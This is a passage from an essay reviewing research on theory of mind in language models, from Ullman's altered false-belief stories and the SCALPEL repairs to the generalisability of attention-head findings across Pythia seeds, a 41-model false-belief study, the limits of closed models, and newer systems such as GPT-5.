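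Ullman concluded that researchers should be sceptical of such abilities by default, and that failures of this kind should outweigh a good average score. This makes sense if a model passes only when a story resembles those in its training data, since another hundred familiar stories would add little evidence. Jones and colleagues object that Ullman did not test his eight alterations on people or extend them to a larger set of stories. They also report that the model Ullman tested had scored 90% in an early version of Kosinski's study. In the later version, which required 16 correct answers per task, it solved only 20% of the tasks, so stricter scoring had exposed much of the weakness without Ullman's alterations.

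Natalie Shapira and colleagues then tested the transparent container more systematically, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were right only 18.8% of the time. Guessing between the two options would have been right 50% of the time, so the models were usually following the label.

Pi, Vadaparty, Bergen and Jones (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tried to find out why. Their method, SCALPEL, spells out one missing step at a time and checks whether the model then answers correctly. They used 14 stories and collected 20 answers to each version from each model.

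| Change to the transparent-container story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 20% |
| "See-through" replaces "transparent" | 19% | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She also "recognizes what is inside" | 54% | 90% |
| She instead "visualizes what is inside" | not tested | 56% |
| She instead "recognizes what it says" | not tested | 27% |

Explaining the word "transparent" made no difference. Saying that Anna looked at the container helped a little, and saying that she recognised the contents solved most of the problem for GPT-4. The last two rows are controls, which show that a longer story or one more mention of Anna's mind would not alone have produced the whole improvement.

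Pi and colleagues doubt that GPT-4 relied only on resemblance to familiar stories, because the repaired versions were no closer to Kosinski's originals than the ones it failed. They suggest that GPT-4 failed because it did not infer that someone who looks at a transparent container will recognise what is in it.

Knowing that glass is see-through is clearly a side matter, and a model that lacked only this knowledge would have been failing a physics question. Inferring what Anna knows from what she sees is much closer to theory of mind, as Pi and colleagues acknowledge, and it is debatable whether this is a side inference or part of the ability itself. The repair that worked was to state in the story what Anna knows, leaving GPT-4 to work out what she must like. So GPT-4 could use what it was told about Anna's knowledge, but often failed to infer that knowledge from what she could see. A deflationary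 reading of this result would be that GPT-4 has no theory of mind, and an inflationary reading would be that it only misunderstood the container.

### People's mistakes

People make the same kinds of error. Pi and colleagues note that people in Strachan and colleagues' study also did relatively poorly on the transparent container task. In EPITOME, the student participants scored only 46% on questions about the feelings of Hemingway's couple. They also took "some of the pizzas" to mean "not all" even when the speaker hadn't checked all the pizzas and so couldn't have known. Jones and colleagues suggest that the wording of that question was ambiguous, and nobody concluded from these errors that the students lacked a theory of mind.

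It is reasonable to give people more benefit of the doubt, because much other evidence shows that adults can reason about what others know. There is less such evidence about models, so the same mistake leaves more doubt about whether a model can. But other explanations for a mistake need testing whether a person or a model made it, and SCALPEL's repairs to the story could be tried on people too. If people answered correctly once the story said that Anna looked at the container, but a model also needed to read that she recognised the ice cream, they would have been failing for different reasons.

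## How far does a result from one model reach?

Most of the models in these experiments are old, and nobody outside OpenAI can run the version of GPT-3 that Trott and his co-authors started with. In *AI as Normal Science*, Munger describes a researcher who spends at least six months on a study of, say, a model's ideological bias. A reviewer then replies that according to X the new version is better, and Munger grants that the reviewer isn't wrong.

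One response is that some findings stay useful longer than others. Reiter (2026), in *comparing performance of llms is not very interesting*, still thinks it is worth knowing when a set of obsolete models all fail in the same way, because the failure may reveal a basic limit of the technology.

The turnover of models can also help guard against "p-hacking", here meaning trying set-ups until one gives the desired result. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas and colleagues, 2026) proposes preregistering a study for the next model to come out, because nobody has been able to try set-ups on it yet. Of seven configurations that produced a hacked result on one model, six failed to do so on its successor, so those six results were probably never about language models in general.

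### Which models is a finding about?

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what would justify applying a finding about one model to another. Psychologists who test a few hundred people usually want to learn about people in general, so they treat them as a sample from a population. Trott thinks most researchers who study the internals of LLMs have a similar aim, but they rarely say what their population is.

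Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, its initial parameters and its training data. Changing any of these gives a different instance. If a developer trains the same design twice on the same text, starting from different random numbers (different "seeds"), the result is two instances, and a fact about one might not hold for the other.

Nobody knows what a representative sample of language models would look like. Psychologists have a similar problem because they have relied too much on English speakers from Western, industrialised countries, but they know roughly whom they left out. Companies and laboratories build models for their own commercial or research purposes, so even a study of every existing model would cover a skewed selection of the possible ones.

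### When do two models share a mechanism?

Internalist findings raise a further problem, because it isn't obvious what it means for two models to have the same mechanism. Many of these findings concern attention heads. A language model processes text as tokens. For each token, an attention head divides its attention among that token and the ones before it, taking more information from those that get a larger share.

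Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, imagines a researcher who finds two heads that connect adjectives to their nouns in Pythia-14m, the smallest Pythia model. They are heads 1 and 2 in layer 4. If someone retrained the model from another seed, there would be no reason to expect heads with those numbers to do that job, because the numbering within a layer is arbitrary. Neuroscientists manage to generalise although no two brains are alike, by comparing cells on their function, connections, development and so on. Trott proposes five ways in which mechanisms might match across models:

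- **Function:** they do the same job, so disabling them changes behaviour in similar ways.
- **Position:** they are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- **Timing:** they appear at a similar point in training.
- **Relation to other parts:** they connect to other components in similar ways.
- **Region of weight space:** their parameters form similar geometric patterns.

Trott considers only the match in function strictly necessary, but each further match makes it more convincing that two mechanisms are the same. By this standard there is a strong case for induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help the model predict whatever followed it. For example, if a text has already mentioned "Marie Curie", they make "Curie" a more likely prediction the next time "Marie" appears. Researchers have found induction heads in models of various sizes, where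 they sit at similar relative depths, emerge at similar times and work with the same kind of partner head.

### A test on 36 small models

Trott tried out the scheme on something even simpler, "1-back" heads, which direct attention to the token immediately before the current one. He used four sizes of Pythia, with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and nine seeds of each. He gave all 36 instances sentences from ten English stories at 16 points in training, and calculated a score for every head:

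R = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)] / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of tokens in the sentence, and A(i, i − 1) is the share of attention from token i that the head directs to the token before it. The sum starts at the second token because the first has nothing before it. In a made-up example with the four tokens "The dog barked loudly", a head directs 0.9 of the attention from "dog" to "The", 0.7 from "barked" to "dog" and 0.5 from "loudly" to "barked", so its score is 2.1 / 3 = 0.7.

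In all four sizes, strong 1-back heads emerged at around 1,000 training steps, when the models had processed about 2 billion of their 300 billion tokens. Larger models developed them slightly earlier and faster, and their strongest heads scored higher. The heads' position in the network was less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, for example, they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4 depending on the seed, and their position varied even more between model sizes.

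The curves for two seeds of the same model size had an average correlation of 0.99, and those for different sizes 0.95. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because any two curves that start low, rise sharply once and level off will correlate well if they rise at about the same time. The agreement on when the heads appear is more informative.

Trott points out that he measured where the heads direct attention and did not test what they contribute to the model's predictions. *How a model got its weights* describes a study he did with Pamela Rivière that tested the heads' contribution to a different ability, working out which sense of a word is meant. For example, "lamb" is meat in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". The Pythia models they tested also began to separate such senses at around 1,000 training steps, and disabling the heads that attended to the word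 that indicates the meaning ("marinated") did more damage than disabling random heads.

However, the heads did not all work the same way. In smaller models, they performed poorly when Trott and Rivière moved the cue word or changed its part of speech, which suggests a simple operation such as attending to the previous token. Heads in larger models performed better, as if they linked nouns to modifiers more generally. Two models can therefore pass the same test for different reasons, just as a person and a model might.

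Trott argues that researchers would still need to generalise from old models to new ones even if software could soon find the mechanisms in any new model automatically. They would have a vast catalogue of mechanisms, but would still need a way to say which models are alike, and in what respects. He also thinks understanding these similarities is part of the purpose of the science. This argument is convincing for a scientist, but less so for an engineer who only wants to know about the model they are working with.

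Another objection is that 1-back heads are too simple, and the 36 instances too similar, to prove much. Trott chose them for that reason. If findings didn't carry over between near-identical models in such an easy case, they would be unlikely to carry over in harder ones. He calls the case a "lower bound" on the problem's tractability. Success here makes harder cases worth testing, but gives little reason to expect that something as complicated as tracking beliefs will develop on the same schedule in every model.

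### Forty-one models read the same stories

The evidence on false beliefs is behavioural. In the study that supplied the explanation of "thinks", Trott and colleagues tested 41 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on the 192 passages from the GPT-3 experiment. The models came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families. Many were instruction-tuned, meaning their developers had trained them further to follow requests.

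After a correction for multiple tests, 14 of the 41 models (34%) were sensitive to knowledge state, all in the right direction. Seven larger models, most of them with 70 billion parameters or more, were also tested through an online service, and all seven were sensitive.

| Who took the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 41 open-weight models, average | 56.4% |
| Best of the 41 (OLMo 2 13B) | 74.5% |
| Seven larger open-weight models | 57.8% to 73.4% |
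| GPT-3 in the original study | 74.5% |
| People in the original study | 82.7% |

Among the 41 models, accuracy rose by about eight percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. Instruction tuning and the amount of training text made no significant difference once the analysis accounted for size. Larger models were not always more accurate, though, and OLMo 2 13B did better than the 32-billion-parameter model in its own family. Rephrasing the passages as questions, which suits instruction-tuned models better, raised those models' average from 59.4% to 62% but did not help the best ones.

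The researchers repeated the test of whether a model's log odds could account for people's answers. For every model, knowing what the character had seen still improved the prediction. The model that most closely matched people explained only 26% of the variation in people's answers between passages.

When GPT-3 was the only model tested, its shortfall could have been peculiar to GPT-3. With 41 models, researchers can see where the human result falls in the range of model results. People's reaction to "thinks" was at the 49th percentile, which is ordinary for a system that learned from text, but their response to what the character had seen was stronger than any model's. Testing a single model can't reveal this difference, because it doesn't show how much such systems vary. It also can't show which properties, such as size, go with a stronger effect.

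The share of models found to be sensitive depends on which models are tested. Adding the seven larger models would raise it from 34% to 44%. Neither figure is an estimate for language models as a whole, because the models weren't chosen at random, and Trott and colleagues limit their claims to the ones they tested.

### Five families and some old stories

The 41 models are also not independent pieces of evidence. An instruction-tuned model starts out as a copy of its base model, and models in a family usually share training methods and much of their training text. Trott and colleagues found that the models' answers clustered strongly by family.

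This matters most for the conclusions about size and training text. The analysis treated each model as a separate data point, which probably made the effect of size look more certain than it is. The eight-point gain is also an average, and may not hold in every family. In the study that followed the Pythia models through training, they stayed near chance at every size.

The amount of training text is even harder to separate from model family, because every Pythia model was trained on the same amount, far less than any OLMo 2 model. The failure to find an effect is therefore weak evidence that the amount doesn't matter. A stricter check would be to estimate the effects from four families and see whether they predict the scores in the fifth. The conclusion that people were more sensitive than the models is safer, because it held for every model in all five families, though five families is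 still a small number.

The stories have a different weakness. They were new when researchers tested GPT-3 on them, but they had been public for a year or more by the time developers trained several of the newer models.

Contamination would normally raise a model's score, so it can't explain why all 41 models fell short of people. It could explain some of the successes, though this seems unlikely for the best performer, OLMo 2, because a search of its training data found none of the scenarios. Such a search requires access to the training data, not just downloadable parameters.

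### The case against closed models

Trott and colleagues left out closed models, which people can use only through a company's website or programming interface. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasons at length. Trott is one of its ten authors.

A closed model can change while its name stays the same. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each had a March and a June 2023 version, and scores on a test of recognising prime numbers differed by up to 60% between the two versions. Companies also retire old versions, after which nobody can repeat experiments run on them.

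A closed product may contain more than a language model, such as hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator. If it solves a problem, outsiders can't tell which part was responsible. Companies also often don't disclose a model's size or how much text it was trained on, so a researcher couldn't include that model in an analysis like the one above.

Closed models also don't provide the probabilities that Trott's method needs. He calculates log odds from the probabilities of two words he has chosen, "box" and "basket". Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and its contemporary Jurassic-1 that gives the probabilities of words a researcher chooses. A researcher can ask a chatbot how likely each word is, but the answer is generated text and may not match the model's internal probabilities.

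Outsiders can't check a closed model for contamination, and Michaelov and colleagues warn that open weights alone aren't enough. They recommend models whose developers also release the training data, code and intermediate versions, as the makers of Pythia and OLMo do.

Avoiding closed models leaves the strongest systems untested. Michaelov and colleagues accept that a high score from a closed model can show that some system is able to do the task at that level, and that researchers who study how AI affects people should test the products people actually use. But they advise against choosing a closed model for research just because it reportedly performs better.

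Testing only open models is the right choice for Trott's question about human learning, because a product with unknown training and unknown parts is a poor measure of what somebody could learn from language alone. But it leaves out the strongest systems, so the results can't safely support claims about a ceiling on what AI can do. The 74.5% is the best score in one sample of open models, and is weak evidence about the limits of newer systems.

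### What newer systems do with beliefs

There is little room left for improvement on short false belief tests. A study in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a task designed to detect the "curse of knowledge", people's tendency to let what they know affect their judgment of what somebody else will think. GPT-5 gave a probability of about 100% that the character would look where they believed the object was, and it showed no sign of the bias. The older GPT-4o was erratic. GPT-5's excellent score also shows that a model can be accurate without resembling people.

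On the false belief items in *OmniToM* (2026), a broader benchmark, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 96 and GPT-5 scored 89, while seven open-weight models ranged from 48 to 86. The best of the seven, with 24 billion parameters, beat one from the same company with 123 billion.

Newer models also do better on altered stories. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before they answer. De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories based on Ullman's principles, since newer models might have been trained on his originals. Reasoning models were consistently more robust to changes in the wording or the story. The researchers attribute this to the models finding the right answer more reliably, and doubt that they have acquired a new kind of reasoning about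 minds.

According to *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026), leading models still score below people on longer and more complicated theory of mind tests. Their scores rose substantially when separate software tracked where people and objects were, and with verified tracking GPT-4o came close to human performance on two benchmarks. A low score on such a test may therefore reflect trouble with this tracking more than a weak theory of mind.

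Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, reversed the false belief task. The test-taker had to make characters believe certain things, true or false, rather than predict what they would believe. It did this by moving objects and sending people in and out of rooms. For example, sending someone out and then moving an object could give them a false belief about where it is. Some goals involved what one character believed about another's beliefs.

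GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform the 40 human participants. The comparison is inexact because the people had to pass two practice tasks to take part, and they used a click-and-drag display while the models chose from a set of commands. The result is still a strong existence proof, and OpenAI has since released newer models.

Slater and colleagues also set each task in five places, including a hospital, a hotel and a military base. The setting affected GPT-5's success more than people's, even though the same rules determine what a character can see and believe in every setting.
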